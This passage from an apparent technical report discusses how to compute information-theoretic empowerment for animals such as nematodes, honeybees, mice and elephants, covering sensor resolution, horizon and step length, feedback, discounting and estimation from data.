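$$C = \tfrac{1}{2}\log_2\!\left(1+\frac{P}{N}\right).$$

When *P* is fifteen times *N*, this gives a capacity of 2 bits. Halving the typical size of the errors divides *N* by four and raises the capacity to 2.97 bits. A mouse can do this by averaging four independent sniffs, provided the smell stays the same. Without noise, a sensor of a continuous quantity could have infinite capacity, as Salge and colleagues point out, because an exact real number can hold unlimited information. The modeller must therefore specify either some noise or a smallest detectable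 difference.

Coarse resolution can also give identical places different scores. If the walker senses only which 3 × 3 block it is in, its one-step score is 0 in the middle of a block, 1 bit at the middle of a side and 1.58 bits in a corner. Salge and colleagues give a similar example with a walker on a line. These differences are real if the blocks match what the animal can resolve, but an artefact if the modeller chose the blocks for convenience.

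### Measured limits

Biologists measure visual acuity, or sharpness of sight, in cycles per degree, the number of pairs of black and white stripes an animal can make out within one degree of its field of view. Caves, Brandley and Johnsen (2018), in *Visual Acuity and the Evolution of Signals*, treat acuity as a limit on the information an animal can extract from what it sees. They compiled estimates for roughly 600 species and found a 10,000-fold range, according to Duke Today's *Details That Look Sharp to People May be Blurry to Their Pets* (2018). People can resolve about 60 cycles per degree, and most insects no more than one. People see over a hundred times more detail than a mouse, which puts the mouse below 0.6 cycles per degree.

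The number of bits gained from eyes a hundred times sharper depends on how the model uses the image. If it uses only the direction of one object along the horizon, the sharper eyes can distinguish a hundred times as many directions, which adds at most 6.6 bits. If it uses the whole image, and each resolvable spot can be light or dark, the sharper eyes resolve 10,000 times as many spots, so the maximum number of bits is 10,000 times higher. Empowerment would rise far less, because no mouse could control all those spots through its own actions.

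A modeller can choose from several figures for the resolution of the honeybee's eye. Researchers have tried to measure it since 1928, with inconsistent results, according to *A new, fluorescence-based method for visualizing the pseudopupil and assessing optical acuity*. The eye's dark colour makes its optics hard to observe, and its resolution differs between the vertical and horizontal directions. In *Visual acuity of the honey bee retina*, Rigosi, Wiederman and O'Carroll (2017) recorded from single light-sensitive cells in foragers. In the sharpest part of the eye, each cell took in a patch less than 1.9° across, about 30 percent smaller than earlier studies had reported. These cells responded to moving dark objects only 0.6° wide with more than 99 percent reliability.

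Whole bees did much worse than the cells' limit of 0.6° in a behavioural test described in *Mechanisms, functions and ecology of colour vision in the honeybee*. They could detect a disc with no colour contrast against its grey background only when it was between 5° and 15° wide. A flower 3 centimetres across appears 0.6° wide from nearly 3 metres away, and 5° to 15° wide from about 34 down to 11 centimetres. The targets were different, so the results don't contradict each other, but a modeller who used the cells' limit would let the bee register the flower from eight times as far away as one who used the behavioural result.

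The behavioural limit seems closer to what the bee perceives, since its brain may discard some of what its eyes pick up. It could still be too low, because a bee may see something without reacting. According to *Effects of object motion on visual acuity in honeybees*, it is also plausible that motion plays a large part in how bees see, in which case tests with still patterns would miss some of their ability. It would make sense to compute the score with both limits and report the range.

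A sensory model based on sight would miss much of what the other three species sense. *C. elegans* has no eyes and finds its way mainly by smell, taste, touch and temperature. Mice feel their way with their whiskers and hear ultrasound. Elephants hear rumbles too low for people, pick up ground vibrations through their feet and rely heavily on smell. These senses respond to different quantities, such as the concentration of an odour or the frequency of a sound. For each sense, the modeller has to work out how many readings the animal can tell apart, and then decide how far readings from different senses can vary independently. For example, when a mouse walks towards cheese, the cheese looks bigger and smells stronger, but both changes give the mouse largely the same information.

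Vision also has a limit in time, the flicker fusion rate, above which a flashing light looks steady. Bees can follow flicker much too fast for people to see. This limit hardly affects the standard empowerment score, which uses only the final sensor reading, but it could matter a lot in a version that includes the readings along the way.

### Why a nerve's information rate is a different quantity

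Neuroscientists can estimate how many bits per second a nerve carries, but that figure is a poor measure of what an animal can sense for computing empowerment, because most of what a nerve carries has nothing to do with the animal's own actions. If a mouse faces a flickering screen that it can't influence or turn away from, its optic nerve carries information about the flicker, but the channel from its actions to its view of the screen has a capacity of zero.

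An experiment in the 2005 paper by Klyubin and colleagues measures the same gap. They fixed a sensor with 16 possible readings, or at most 4 bits, and let the program choose up to ten moves for the walker, each at most four cells in any direction along the grid. Near the source, the best sets of moves achieved the full 4 bits. With the walker 20 cells to the east, they achieved only 2.81 bits, because the walker couldn't get far enough in four steps to produce all 16 readings. When longer jumps were allowed, the score reached 4 bits everywhere they tried.

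A nerve's capacity sets a ceiling on empowerment, since the animal can't perceive more of its own influence through a nerve than the nerve can transmit. To get this ceiling in bits, the modeller multiplies the nerve's transmission rate by the duration of one reading. The rate that neuroscientists measure depends on the stimuli they present, so it may be lower than the true capacity. The ceiling may also be irrelevant if the animal has few actions to choose from. A mouse choosing once among 40 syllables can have at most 5.32 bits of empowerment, even if its optic nerve could deliver thousands of bits.

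### The route as well as the destination

Klyubin and colleagues point out that turning a page with the left hand or the right has the same result if one considers only which page is open afterwards, but different results if one includes what the reader feels while turning it. They allow for a sensor that covers everything that happens along the way, and even one that includes the agent's memory.

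On the open grid, such a sensor raises the walker's ten-step score from 7.79 to 23.2 bits for every starting cell. The walker has 9,765,625 sequences of ten actions, and each counts as a separate outcome because it traces a different path. Salge and colleagues warn that an agent that remembers all its actions gets the same maximal score everywhere, so the score can't be used to compare locations. They call this the "Tragedy of the Greek Gods", because an all-knowing and all-powerful agent sees no structure in the world.

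The score depends on whether the sensor records where the walker has been or which actions it took. Beside a long straight fence, pushing against the fence and standing still leave the walker in the same place. A record of places can't distinguish the two, so the ten-step score falls by 1.4 bits to 21.8 bits. If the sensor records only the final position, the fence lowers the score by 0.87 bits. A record of actions shows no loss because it includes the push itself, so the score would be the same even in a sealed box.

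Real animals are somewhere in between. A mouse feels its limbs move and remembers something of its route, but surely not enough to distinguish ten million possibilities. If the purpose is to detect what happens to the animal's surroundings, it may make sense to leave out its sense of its own movements, or to compute the score with and without it. Salge and colleagues similarly suggest that a designer who wants a robot to concentrate on changing its location can compute its empowerment from a location sensor alone.

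### Hunger, injury and death

Animals also sense the state of their own bodies. Including hunger in the sensory model can make a cell with food count for more than bare ground. Suppose the walker starts hungry, food lies three cells away, and the walker eats it on entering that cell. After ten steps, it can be hungry in any of 218 cells or fed in any of 113, which makes 331 outcomes, or 8.37 bits. Blocking the food cell lowers the score by 0.60 bits, compared with 0.02 bits for a walker that senses only its position.

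The calculation would be identical if the cell contained thorns and the walker sensed soreness instead of hunger. The walker could then finish sore or unhurt, and the thorns would raise its score by 0.58 bits compared with an empty grid. Over a longer period, a wound that slows the walker down would reduce the number of places it can reach, and a meal would increase it. A modeller who adds feelings to the sensor but uses a short horizon therefore scores hazards as highly as food.

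The modeller must also decide whether "dead" counts as a sensor reading. An animal that is already dead scores zero, but a living animal may have death among its options. For example, with ten steps to take from the edge of a long cliff, the walker can finish alive in 121 cells, which gives 6.92 bits. Counting "dead" as one more reading raises the score to 6.93 bits, and using the full view of the world, which distinguishes the 19 places where the body might land, raises it to 7.13. These differences are small because the walker has so many other options. On a ledge where it can only stay or fall, it scores 1 bit if "dead" counts as a reading and 0 if it doesn't.

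It seems wrong to count killing itself as one of an animal's options, so a modeller should leave out action sequences that lead to certain death. If the risk of death is the same whatever the animal does, the modeller can keep the "dead" reading. Like a sensor failure, it carries no information about the animal's actions. If a predator has a 10 percent chance of killing the walker within ten steps wherever the walker goes, empowerment falls by 10 percent, from 7.79 to 7.01 bits.

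### Harm that the animal does not notice

Some spiders decorate their webs with zigzags of white silk. Duke Today reports that birds can spot the zigzags from as far as six feet away, but they are virtually invisible to house flies. The web still reduces a fly's empowerment, because a fly that hits it stops moving. A cause the animal can't see still affects its empowerment if it changes something the animal does sense.

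The score leaves out an effect only if the effect reaches none of the animal's senses within the horizon. If a mouse eats an odourless poison that makes it ill after a day, a score with a one-minute horizon does not change. If a chemical makes the mouse sterile, the score reflects the loss only if the horizon is long enough to include the litter the mouse would have had.

Klyubin and colleagues defend leaving such effects out. They imagine a neurosurgeon who notices that you can make a particular neuron in your brain fire. If you never perceive the result, directly or indirectly, you will never know you have this control. They therefore define what an agent does by what it perceives, rather than by the influence it appears to have from a "god's eye view". Leaving these effects out also makes practical sense, because every step a mouse takes leaves a slightly different pattern of scent, dust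 and warmth on the floor. If all of that counted, nearly every sequence of actions would have its own outcome, and the mouse's empowerment would be almost the same in a cage as in a field.

Effects the animal doesn't perceive should arguably count because the score is meant to measure its interests, and a poisoned mouse is worse off even before it feels ill. The modeller may also be wrong about what the animal perceives. Before Rigosi and colleagues made their recordings, a careful model of the honeybee would have underestimated how finely it sees and treated some changes its eyes can detect as imperceptible. Similarly, a model that omits a sense biologists have yet to discover could hide a real loss.

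Adding the missing quantities to the sensor doesn't solve the problem. If the sensor also reads the level of poison in the mouse's blood, a mouse that can choose between clean and poisoned food has more distinguishable outcomes than one with only clean food. The poison therefore raises the mouse's score, as the thorns did. It is better to restrict the score to what the animal can perceive, look far enough ahead for slow harms to take effect, and measure health and survival separately.

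### The sensor as a matrix

Current work makes the choice of sensor explicit. Shah, Polani and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-Agent Empowerment and Emergence of Complex Behavior in Groups*, describe the state of the world as a list of numbers *X* and multiply it by a sensor matrix *C* to get what the agent senses. With noise *Z* added, the reading is *Y* = *CX* + *Z*. For a mouse whose state consists of its east–west position, its north–south position, its hunger and the poison in its blood, a modeller might write

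$$C=\begin{pmatrix}1&0&0&0\\0&1&0&0\\0&0&1&0\end{pmatrix}.$$

The fourth column contains only zeros, so the poison doesn't affect the reading. If *C* is the identity matrix, with ones down the diagonal and zeros elsewhere, the mouse senses everything, as in the full view. The noise keeps the capacity finite and sets the resolution. It has to be in the same units as the readings. If the modeller switches the positions from metres to centimetres without rescaling the noise, each position reading can gain up to 6.6 bits. Range is harder to represent, because a fixed matrix applies equally at every distance.

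Shah and colleagues describe the matrix as selecting the parts of an agent's future state that the agent "seeks to control". These can be the same parts that a simulated agent senses, because the designer chooses both, but they can differ for an animal. A mouse can smell many things it has no interest in changing. Removing those from the matrix would introduce assumptions about the mouse's goals, which empowerment was meant to avoid.

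In both of the 2026 experiments by Shah and colleagues, each agent senses only its own angle. One experiment has two pendulums joined by an elastic tendon, and the other has a flock of 125 agents that tend to align with their neighbours. When each member of the flock maximised its own empowerment, the flock split into two streams heading in opposite directions. In an earlier model by Charlesworth and Turner, agents see their neighbours through a simple retina and try to keep many future views open. Those flocks stayed together and flew the same way. Shah and colleagues say the precise choice of sensor matters, and it may well explain part of this difference. But the two models also differ in their mathematics and in how the agents move, and neither 2026 experiment changes the sensor while holding everything else fixed.

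## How far ahead should the score look, and how long is one step?

The horizon is the number of steps multiplied by the step length, so choosing any two of these fixes the third. Two people who both use a ten-second horizon for a mouse can still compute different scores if one divides it into ten steps and the other into two. "Five-step empowerment" is a complete description for a grid walker, but for a mouse the modeller also needs to state how long a step lasts.

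### Dividing the same ten seconds

Suppose the grid walker travels at one metre per second on open ground, senses its exact position and can turn only between steps.

| Steps in ten seconds | Step length | End states | Empowerment (bits) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 seconds | 5 | 2.32 |
| 2 | 5 seconds | 13 | 3.70 |
| 5 | 2 seconds | 61 | 5.93 |
| 10 | 1 second | 221 | 7.79 |
| 20 | 0.5 seconds | 841 | 9.72 |

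In every row, the walker can get at most ten metres away. Its score rises because shorter steps give it more chances to turn, so it can finish in more places.

The gain from shorter steps also depends on the sensor. If the walker can only tell which square metre it is in, going from 10 steps to 20 raises the number of end states from 221 to 231, and the score from 7.79 to 7.85 bits. Steps much shorter than this add almost nothing, because the sensor can't distinguish the extra positions. If the steps are too long, the model leaves out real options. For example, a mouse modelled with ten-second steps could not turn a corner halfway through one.

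This suggests setting the step length by how quickly the animal can change its behavior. For a mouse, the 0.3-second syllables that MoSeq finds are a reasonable choice. Reaction time is another, at least if the model lets the animal respond to what it senses, because a shorter step would allow responses faster than the nervous system can produce. Neither determines how many steps ahead the score should look.

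### The maze at one, five and 100 steps

In the 10 × 10 maze of Klyubin and colleagues, where only the number of steps changes, the one-step score depends only on the walls around the walker's own cell. Salge and colleagues point out that over one step, a walker in a locked room with the walls one step away scores the same as a walker in an open field. For example, a walker in the middle of a room of 3 × 3 cells scores 2.32 bits, the same as in the field. Over ten steps, the score is 3.17 bits in the room and 7.79 bits in the field.

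Besides walls, a one-step score can also miss the effect of a mechanism added to the agent. In *To Throw a Stone with Six Birds*, Tsiokos (2026) simulated an agent on a small ring and found that adding one mechanism left its one-step score unchanged but raised its score at horizons of two or more steps.

With five steps, scores in the maze run from 3.46 to 5.52 bits. High-scoring cells tend to have a short average distance to all the other cells in the maze, including those far outside the five-step range. Salge and colleagues say this pattern can't hold in general, because the surroundings might be completely different just beyond the horizon. In a later study with a pushable box, the pattern did not hold when the walker was too far away to reach the box in time.

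With 100 steps, the walker can get from any cell to any other, so every cell scores log₂ 100 = 6.64 bits and the map is flat. This is called saturation, and most worlds this size reach it in far fewer than 100 steps. In an empty 10 × 10 room, opposite corners are 18 steps apart, so every cell gets the maximal score from 18 steps on. Schneider, Krug and colleagues (2025), in *Information-Theoretic Policy Pre-Training with Empowerment*, computed maps of a different grid world and found the 32-step map already mostly uniform.

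A saturated score is the same everywhere, but some changes to the whole world can still change it. For example, a walker could be in the fifth row and fifth column of an empty 10 × 10 room when we add a wall between the fifth and sixth columns. The wall could be solid or have a gap at its far end, in the tenth row.

| Room | 5 steps (bits) | 100 steps (bits) |
|---|---|---|
| No wall | 5.88 | 6.64 |
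| Wall with a gap | 5.09 | 6.64 |
| Wall without a gap | 5.09 | 5.64 |

At five steps, the wall reduces the walker's empowerment by 0.80 bits whether or not it has a gap, because the walker can't get through the gap in time. At 100 steps, the wall reduces it by exactly one bit if there is no gap, and not at all if there is one. Someone assessing a fence across an elephant's range would want both numbers, because the short horizon exaggerates the effect of a fence with a gate and the long horizon ignores the detour to reach it.

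The map can also go flat with a short horizon if the walker remembers all its actions. The walker then has a different reading for every action sequence, so every cell scores *n* log₂ 5. With a long horizon, it has far more sequences than there are cells, so every cell scores log₂ 100. The "Tragedy of the Greek Gods" covers both cases, because in each the score reaches one of its two limits in every state. Salge and colleagues conclude that an agent's scores show structure only if both its power and its senses are limited, and they describe the right levels as an open research question. For an animal, lengthening the horizon and refining the sensor are therefore not independent improvements.

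### A hunt lowers the score before it raises it

The horizon can also determine whether an event counts as good or bad for an animal. Klyubin and colleagues describe a predator that loses empowerment during the chase and gains it later by eating.

Suppose the walker is a predator on open ground with enough energy for ten moves, and a chase uses six of them. With four moves left, it can reach 41 cells in the next ten steps instead of 221, so its score falls from 7.79 to 5.36 bits. If the chase succeeds, suppose the meal supplies energy for 20 more moves, starting after the tenth step. Over 30 steps, the predator can then reach 1,201 cells and scores 10.23 bits, compared with 7.79 if it had skipped the chase. If the chase fails, its score stays at 5.36 bits however far ahead the modeller looks. In this example, a chase raises the average 30-step score only if it succeeds more than about half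 the time.

To capture the benefit, the model needs both a long horizon and a way for the animal to regain energy. Tsiokos limits an agent to action sequences that use no more than its starting resources, and acknowledges that this rule can be inaccurate when the agent replenishes them. Under that rule, the predator could never use the energy from its meal, so hunting would lower its score at every horizon.

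In *The Conditions of Physical Embodiment Enable Generalization and Care*, Christov-Moore, Juliani and colleagues (2025) also argue that an agent pursuing short-term empowerment will generally act differently from one pursuing long-term empowerment. They treat staying alive as keeping options open on several timescales at once. If they are right, even a single animal may have no single correct horizon.

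### Lifespans, speeds and ranges

Many biological timescales could set the horizon, and they vary widely between species. The table gives round figures for the four animals used throughout this report.

| Animal | Lifespan | Travel speed | Width of range | Body length |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *C. elegans* | 18 days | 0.2 mm per second | 5 cm | 1 mm |
| Honeybee (summer worker) | 5 weeks | 7 m per second | 12 km | 1.5 cm |
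| House mouse | 2 years | 0.2 m per second | 10 m | 8 cm |
| African elephant | 60 years | 1 m per second | 36 km | 6 m |

The values in every row vary a lot. Winter honeybees live for months. Most wild mice die before they are a year old, so the two years is for captive mice. The mouse's range is for one living in a building with food nearby, and mice outdoors can range much more widely. An elephant's range can be tens of square kilometres where water is plentiful or more than 10,000 in a desert. The 36 kilometres is the width of a circular range of 1,000 square kilometres. A worm has no home range in the usual sense, so the 5 centimetres is the size of a piece of rotting fruit. The bee's range is a circle of 6 kilometres around the hive, which covers most foraging trips.

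To convert these figures into numbers of steps, suppose one step is the time the animal takes to travel its own body length. A step then lasts 5 seconds for the worm, 0.4 seconds for the mouse, 6 seconds for the elephant and about 2 milliseconds for a bee in flight.

| Animal | Crossing the range | One day | Lifespan |
|---|---|---|---|
| *C. elegans* | 4 minutes (50 steps) | 17,280 steps | 311,000 steps |
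| Honeybee | 29 minutes (800,000 steps) | 40 million steps | 1.4 billion steps |
| House mouse | 50 seconds (125 steps) | 216,000 steps | 158 million steps |
| African elephant | 10 hours (6,000 steps) | 14,400 steps | 316 million steps |

For the mouse, the horizon ranges from under a minute to two years, a factor of more than a million. The number of possible action sequences grows exponentially with the number of steps, so direct calculation is far from feasible for the longer horizons.

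The body-length rule seems natural for the worm, the mouse and the elephant, but not for the bee, which can't change course every 2 milliseconds. With a step of a tenth of a second, the bee would cross its range in about 17,000 steps instead of 800,000. If all four animals had one-second steps, the mouse would need the fewest to cross its range, followed by the worm, the bee and the elephant. With body-length steps, the order from fewest steps to most is worm, mouse, elephant, bee. The choice of step length can therefore help reverse a ranking of species by empowerment.

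### What each timescale would measure

If position is all the animal senses, the score saturates once the horizon is long enough for the animal to cross its whole range, because every starting place then gives nearly the same score. Crossing time is therefore close to the longest useful horizon for a score meant to show that one part of the range is better than another, or that a fence forces a long detour. A one-day horizon is too long for this purpose in all four species, by a factor of about 2.4 for the elephant and 1,700 for the mouse.

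A foraging bout is tied more closely to the animal's needs. A honeybee's trip typically lasts half an hour to an hour, and a worm taken off its food searches nearby for about 15 minutes before going farther away. But a bout isn't the same kind of thing in every species. Elephants feed for most of their waking hours, so it is hard to say where one bout ends.

A day has the advantage of being the same length for every animal and covering a full cycle of feeding and rest for a mouse or an elephant. But it is a much larger share of a short life, and one day of a worm's 18 corresponds to more than three years of an elephant's 60. A season matters a lot to an elephant, which may depend on one area in the rains and another in the dry months, but a summer worker bee or a worm usually dies before the season ends.

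Setting the horizon to the same fraction of each animal's lifespan would deal with that problem. A thousandth of a lifespan is 26 minutes for the worm, 50 minutes for the bee, 18 hours for the mouse and 22 days for the elephant. These horizons look sensible, but there is no biological reason to choose a thousandth rather than a hundredth.

Using the full lifespan as the horizon avoids having to choose a fraction of it, and would cover slow poisons, injuries and the loss of a dry-season water source. But it makes a standard score nearly useless for its original purpose, since a mouse has time to visit every corner of the house thousands of times. If the horizon exceeds the longest possible life, the animal is dead at the end whatever it does, so its empowerment is zero.

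A generation is the natural horizon if empowerment is meant as a proxy for evolutionary fitness. It is about three or four days for the worm, 11 weeks for the mouse and 25 years for the elephant. It doesn't work for an individual honeybee, because workers rarely reproduce. The horizon would have to be the time a colony takes to produce a new colony, often about a year, and most of the workers alive at the start would die long before then.

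Body mass alone does not determine the horizon, because the time a mammal takes to cross its home range rises faster with mass than its lifespan does. Across mammals, lifespan rises roughly with the fifth or fourth root of body mass, whereas the area of the home range rises at least in proportion to mass. A 4,000-kilogram elephant is 200,000 times as heavy as a 20-gram mouse, so these rules predict that it lives 11 to 21 times as long and has a range at least 450 times as wide. An elephant walks only about five times as fast as a mouse, so it should take at least 90 times as long to cross its range. A horizon based on crossing time therefore covers a much larger share of an elephant's life than of a mouse's.

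The differences in the table are even larger. The elephant's lifespan is 30 times the mouse's, and its crossing time is 720 times the mouse's, mainly because a mouse in a kitchen needs so little space. Such laws describe averages with a lot of scatter, and those for mammals don't apply to insects. A honeybee weighs about a two-hundredth as much as a mouse, but its range is 1,200 times as wide.

### How far ahead animals plan and sense

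The score could instead look only as far ahead as the animal does. The evidence for planning comes mostly from other species. In *Apes Save Tools for Future Use* (2006), Mulcahy and Call let bonobos and orangutans choose from several tools, then sent them out of the room. Some took a suitable tool and brought it back to get a reward an hour later, or the next morning after 14 hours. In *Planning for the Future by Western Scrub-Jays* (2007), Raby and colleagues taught jays that they would get no breakfast if they woke up in one compartment. When the jays unexpectedly had food to store in the evening, they stored more of it in that compartment. In *Ravens Parallel Great Apes in Flexible Planning for Tool-Use and Bartering* (2017), Kabadayi and Osvath reported that ravens prepared for events up to 17 hours away.

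The experimenters chose these delays, so they don't show the longest delays the animals could handle. Critics also doubt that the animals imagined the future. *What Can Associative Learning Do for Planning?* (Lind, 2018) used simulations to show that an animal could learn to pick the right object because earlier rewards had made the object valuable. If the ravens chose this way, the 17 hours is a measure of how long a raven will wait rather than how far ahead it plans.

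For the four recurring species the evidence is more indirect. In rats, cells that represent places sometimes fire in an order that runs ahead along a possible route, and mice have the same kind of cells. This suggests a horizon of seconds or minutes. Honeybees use another bee's dance to find flowers kilometres away, and elephants head straight for waterholes far beyond what they can see, but both could do this without comparing alternative futures. There is no good evidence that *C. elegans* plans, so its horizon would be one step or none.

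How far an animal can sense may determine whether planning helps it. In *Spatial Planning with Long Visual Range Benefits Escape from Visual Predators in Complex Naturalistic Environments*, Mugan and MacIver (2020) simulated a prey animal trying to reach a refuge while a predator hunted it. In some simulations the prey planned by imagining possible moves and the predator's responses, and in others it relied on habit. Planning helped little when the prey could see only a short way, as in water, or when the ground was fully open. It helped most in landscapes with patches of cover and open space, where the prey could see far enough to choose a route and had somewhere to hide.

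A modeller could apply this idea by setting the horizon to sensing range divided by speed. A mouse that can make out an object up to 2 metres away and walks at 0.2 metres per second would have a horizon of ten seconds. But sensing range depends on the object and the sense. An elephant might smell water from kilometres away yet not notice a thin wire until it is close, so the model would need a different range for each.

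A more basic objection to setting the horizon by planning span is that empowerment describes what the body could do with the controller removed, and planning is part of the controller. A worm in a drying piece of fruit loses most of its future options whether or not it foresees anything. It can also reach distant food without a plan, by following a smell and correcting its course. Planning span seems relevant to which options an animal can choose deliberately, but it would be a poor reason to ignore a harm that arrives beyond that span.

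### Fixed sequences over a long horizon

The standard formula is open-loop, so it leaves out corrections like the worm's. A one-day score for a mouse is computed over lists of 216,000 movements. Each list is fixed at the start, and the mouse carries it out even if a cat appears partway through.

Feedback makes no difference in a world without chance, because a walker that knows where it starts can work out everything it will sense on the way. The grid and maze scores are therefore the same with or without it. When chance plays a part, the gap between the two scores can grow with the horizon. Suppose a honeybee flies along a line, and each second the wind shifts it by a random amount with a variance of 1 square metre. Over *n* seconds, the bee can choose among destinations with a variance of *n*² square metres. If it follows a fixed plan, the shifts add up to a variance of *n*. If it senses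 its position every second and corrects for the previous gust, only the last gust remains, with a variance of 1. Ignoring the effort of correcting, the bell-curve formula for capacity gives the following scores.

| Horizon | Fixed plan (bits) | With feedback (bits) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 second | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 10 seconds | 1.73 | 3.33 |
| 100 seconds | 3.33 | 6.64 |
| 1,000 seconds | 4.98 | 9.97 |

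Feedback makes no difference to the score over one second but doubles it over a long flight. Salge and colleagues expected feedback to matter little in most scenarios. That may be right for short horizons and orderly worlds, but it seems unlikely over an animal's day.

The effect is stronger if small errors grow. In the pole-balancing simulation by Klyubin and colleagues, the score covers ten pushes on the cart, all chosen in advance. The score is zero beyond a critical angle, because the pole then falls whatever the pushes are. A controller that recalculated the score before every push kept the pole upright, but a fixed list of a thousand pushes would almost certainly fail, because even a tiny error at the start would grow until the pole fell. A long open-loop horizon would therefore make the cart appear to have no control over a pole it can keep balanced.

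Computing a score with feedback requires a different formula. Ordinary mutual information goes wrong because an animal that reacts to its surroundings has actions that are correlated with them. If the bee turns left whenever the wind blows it right, its turns carry information about the wind, but the bee did not cause the wind. Capdepuy (2010), in *Informational Principles of Perception-Action Loops and Collective Behaviours*, handles this with directed information, a quantity that James Massey introduced in 1990 and that counts only influence running forwards from actions to later states. For two actions *A*₁ and *A*₂, an intermediate state *R*₂ and a final state *R*₃, it is

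$$I(A_1;R_3) + I(A_2;R_3\mid A_1,R_2).$$

The first term is the information the first action gives about the final state. The second is the information the second action adds once the first action and the intermediate state are known. Closed-loop empowerment is the maximum of this sum over all the ways the second action could depend on the first action and the intermediate state. Capdepuy set out the theory but did not use long horizons with feedback in the rest of his thesis.

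He also separates feedback from which readings count as the outcome. A mouse can use what it senses along the way while its score depends only on where it ends up. *Goal Revelation as a Bridge Between Information-Theoretic Empowerment and Capability-Based Human Power* (2026) instead counts the whole path, for a human working alongside a robot. For an animal over a long horizon, counting the whole path could bring back the flat map, because nearly every sequence of actions leaves a different path. Allowing feedback but counting only the final reading seems better for detecting changes in an animal's surroundings.

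### A cutoff or a gradual discount

So far the horizon has been a hard cutoff, so that an outcome at step *n* counts fully and one at step *n* + 1 not at all. Schneider and colleagues propose discounting instead. They compute the score for one step, two steps and so on, and add up the results with shrinking weights:

$$\mathfrak{E}_\lambda = \sum_{k=0}^{H} \lambda^k\,\mathfrak{E}_{k+1}.$$

The discount factor λ is between 0 and 1, and *H* is the length of the whole episode. The sum still differs between cells when the long-horizon scores are equal, because the short-horizon terms differ and the saturated terms add the same amount to every cell. In the closed room of 3 × 3 cells, the middle and the corner both score 3.17 bits at any cutoff of four steps or more. With λ = 0.95 and weights scaled to add up to one, the discounted sum is 3.13 bits for the middle and 3.06 for the corner. Without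 the scaling, the total isn't the capacity of any channel, because it adds up several overlapping measurements of the same influence.

Schneider and colleagues tested this on simulated agents, which they trained first to seek high empowerment and then to reach particular goals. Agents learnt the goals more slowly if the horizon in the first stage was too short or too long. The results depended on the number of steps but hardly on λ, so the researchers set λ to 0.95 throughout and consider the problem of choosing a horizon solved.

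A discount factor does not solve the problem of choosing a horizon for animals, because it contains a timescale. With λ = 0.95, half the total weight is on roughly the first 14 steps, which take the mouse about 5 seconds and the elephant about 80 seconds if a step is one body length. To put half the weight on the first hour, the mouse would need λ = 0.99992. Learning speed in a grid world is also an easy test, since an agent can benefit from a rough map, and it is weak evidence of whether a score reflects an animal's interests.

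The discount can also change which places score highest. In *The Geometry of Empowerment* (Ji, Levine and colleagues, 2026), the agent chooses among skills, which are rules for reacting to each state, and the outcome is its state at a random stopping time. The average number of steps before stopping is one with a discount factor of 0.5 and 19 with a factor of 0.95. The researchers computed scores in rooms divided by a wall with a door. At 0.5, high scores appeared at the door in one case and in the middle of each half in another, while at 0.95 they tracked the door's position. This method includes feedback and, unlike the weighted sum, still gives the capacity of a single channel.

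Mortality is one biological reason to discount. If an animal has the same chance of dying at each step whatever it does, its *n*-step score is multiplied by its chance of surviving *n* steps. Suppose the walker on open ground has a 1 percent chance of dying at each step. Its score is 7.0 bits over ten steps, peaks at 8.1 over 27 steps, and falls to 5.2 over 100. The peak can serve as the horizon, so nobody has to choose one. *Control Capacity of Partially Observable Dynamic Systems in Continuous Time* (2017) reports a similar result for a different class of systems, where a characteristic horizon can emerge from the dynamics alone and is linked to the controller's power.

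Real death rates would not justify the discounts that researchers use in simulations. If λ = 0.95 were a mouse's chance of surviving each 0.4-second step, the mouse would have an even chance of dying within about 5 seconds. If it has a 1 percent chance of dying each day, its discount would take about ten weeks to reach one half, and the map of the house would be flat for almost all of that time.

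### Acting now and reading the result later

A single horizon also combines two durations that a modeller may want to set separately. *Intrinsic Motivation in Dynamical Control Systems* (Tiomkin, Nemenman and colleagues, 2022) defines a generalised empowerment with three settings: how long the agent acts, how long a gap follows, and when observation of the results ends. In standard empowerment, the agent acts until a single final observation. At the other extreme, the agent acts once and the result is observed much later, so the score depends on whether the effect of that action grows or dies away.

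This suits harms that take a long time to appear. For an elephant fenced off from water, a modeller could consider one day of walking (14,400 steps) and read the result a week or two later. If no route within that day leads to water, every sequence of steps ends in death, so the score is zero. The modeller can capture the delayed harm without considering every movement during the delay.

The difficulty is deciding what the elephant does in the gap. Tiomkin and colleagues treat actions as small pushes on a system that otherwise follows its own course, which makes sense for the pendulums they simulate. But an elephant that took no action for two weeks would die of thirst, even if it had spent the first day walking to a river. The modeller therefore has to give it some default behaviour, such as drinking when thirsty and staying near water, which brings back the habits that empowerment was supposed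 to leave out.

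## Can the score be estimated for a real animal?

After choosing the actions, sensor and horizon, a modeller still needs a world model, which gives the probability of each later sensor reading after each sequence of actions. The modeller can specify these probabilities for a grid world but has to estimate them for a real animal, even for sequences the animal never performs. This seems feasible for a few actions over a few steps where researchers can run experiments, but a score for an elephant over a whole day would depend mostly on assumptions.

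### Why tracking data are not enough

Suppose an elephant wears a tracking collar for several years. The wet and dry seasons are equally long, and it rains every evening in the wet season and never in the dry season. The elephant walks away from the river on 90 percent of wet-season days and towards it on 90 percent of dry-season days. In the records, rain follows 90 percent of the walks away from the river and 10 percent of the walks towards it. A modeller who treats the walks as actions and the rain as the sensor reading would calculate that the elephant has 0.53 bits of empowerment over the weather. Its true score is zero, because the rain would have come whichever way it walked. Tides would cause the same error for a shore animal that moves when the water falls.

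Measuring an action's effect requires knowing what would happen if someone set the action from outside, whatever the circumstances. Salge and colleagues define empowerment in terms of such interventions. They accept observational records only when the modeller can rule out both a common cause of the action and the reading, and any influence of the reading on the action. Here, the season is a common cause. In Tsiokos's simulation of the same problem, an outside schedule scored 1 bit when the model wrongly treated it as the agent's choice, and 0 bits when the model was correct.

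The modeller can correct the elephant's score by analysing each season separately, but this works only for causes the modeller knows about and has recorded. The elephant must also sometimes depart from its usual behaviour for the season. If it always walked towards the river in the dry season, the records would contain nothing about what happens when it walks away.

Records can also hide control that an animal has. Honeybees fan their wings when the brood nest gets too warm, keeping it close to 35°C. They correct the temperature so well that it is about the same on days with a lot of fanning as on days with none. Someone who looked only at the records might conclude that fanning has no effect.

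### The Blahut–Arimoto algorithm

If chance plays a part and the modeller knows the probabilities, the standard way to find the channel capacity is the Blahut–Arimoto algorithm, which Richard Blahut and Suguru Arimoto published separately in 1972. Counting end states is not enough in this case.

As a small example, a mouse on the floor can stay there or try to jump onto a shelf, which it reaches half the time. It senses only whether it is on the floor or the shelf.

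1. Give each action the same probability, here 0.5.
2. Work out the average probability *q(s)* of each reading. The mouse ends up on the shelf with probability 0.25 and on the floor with probability 0.75.
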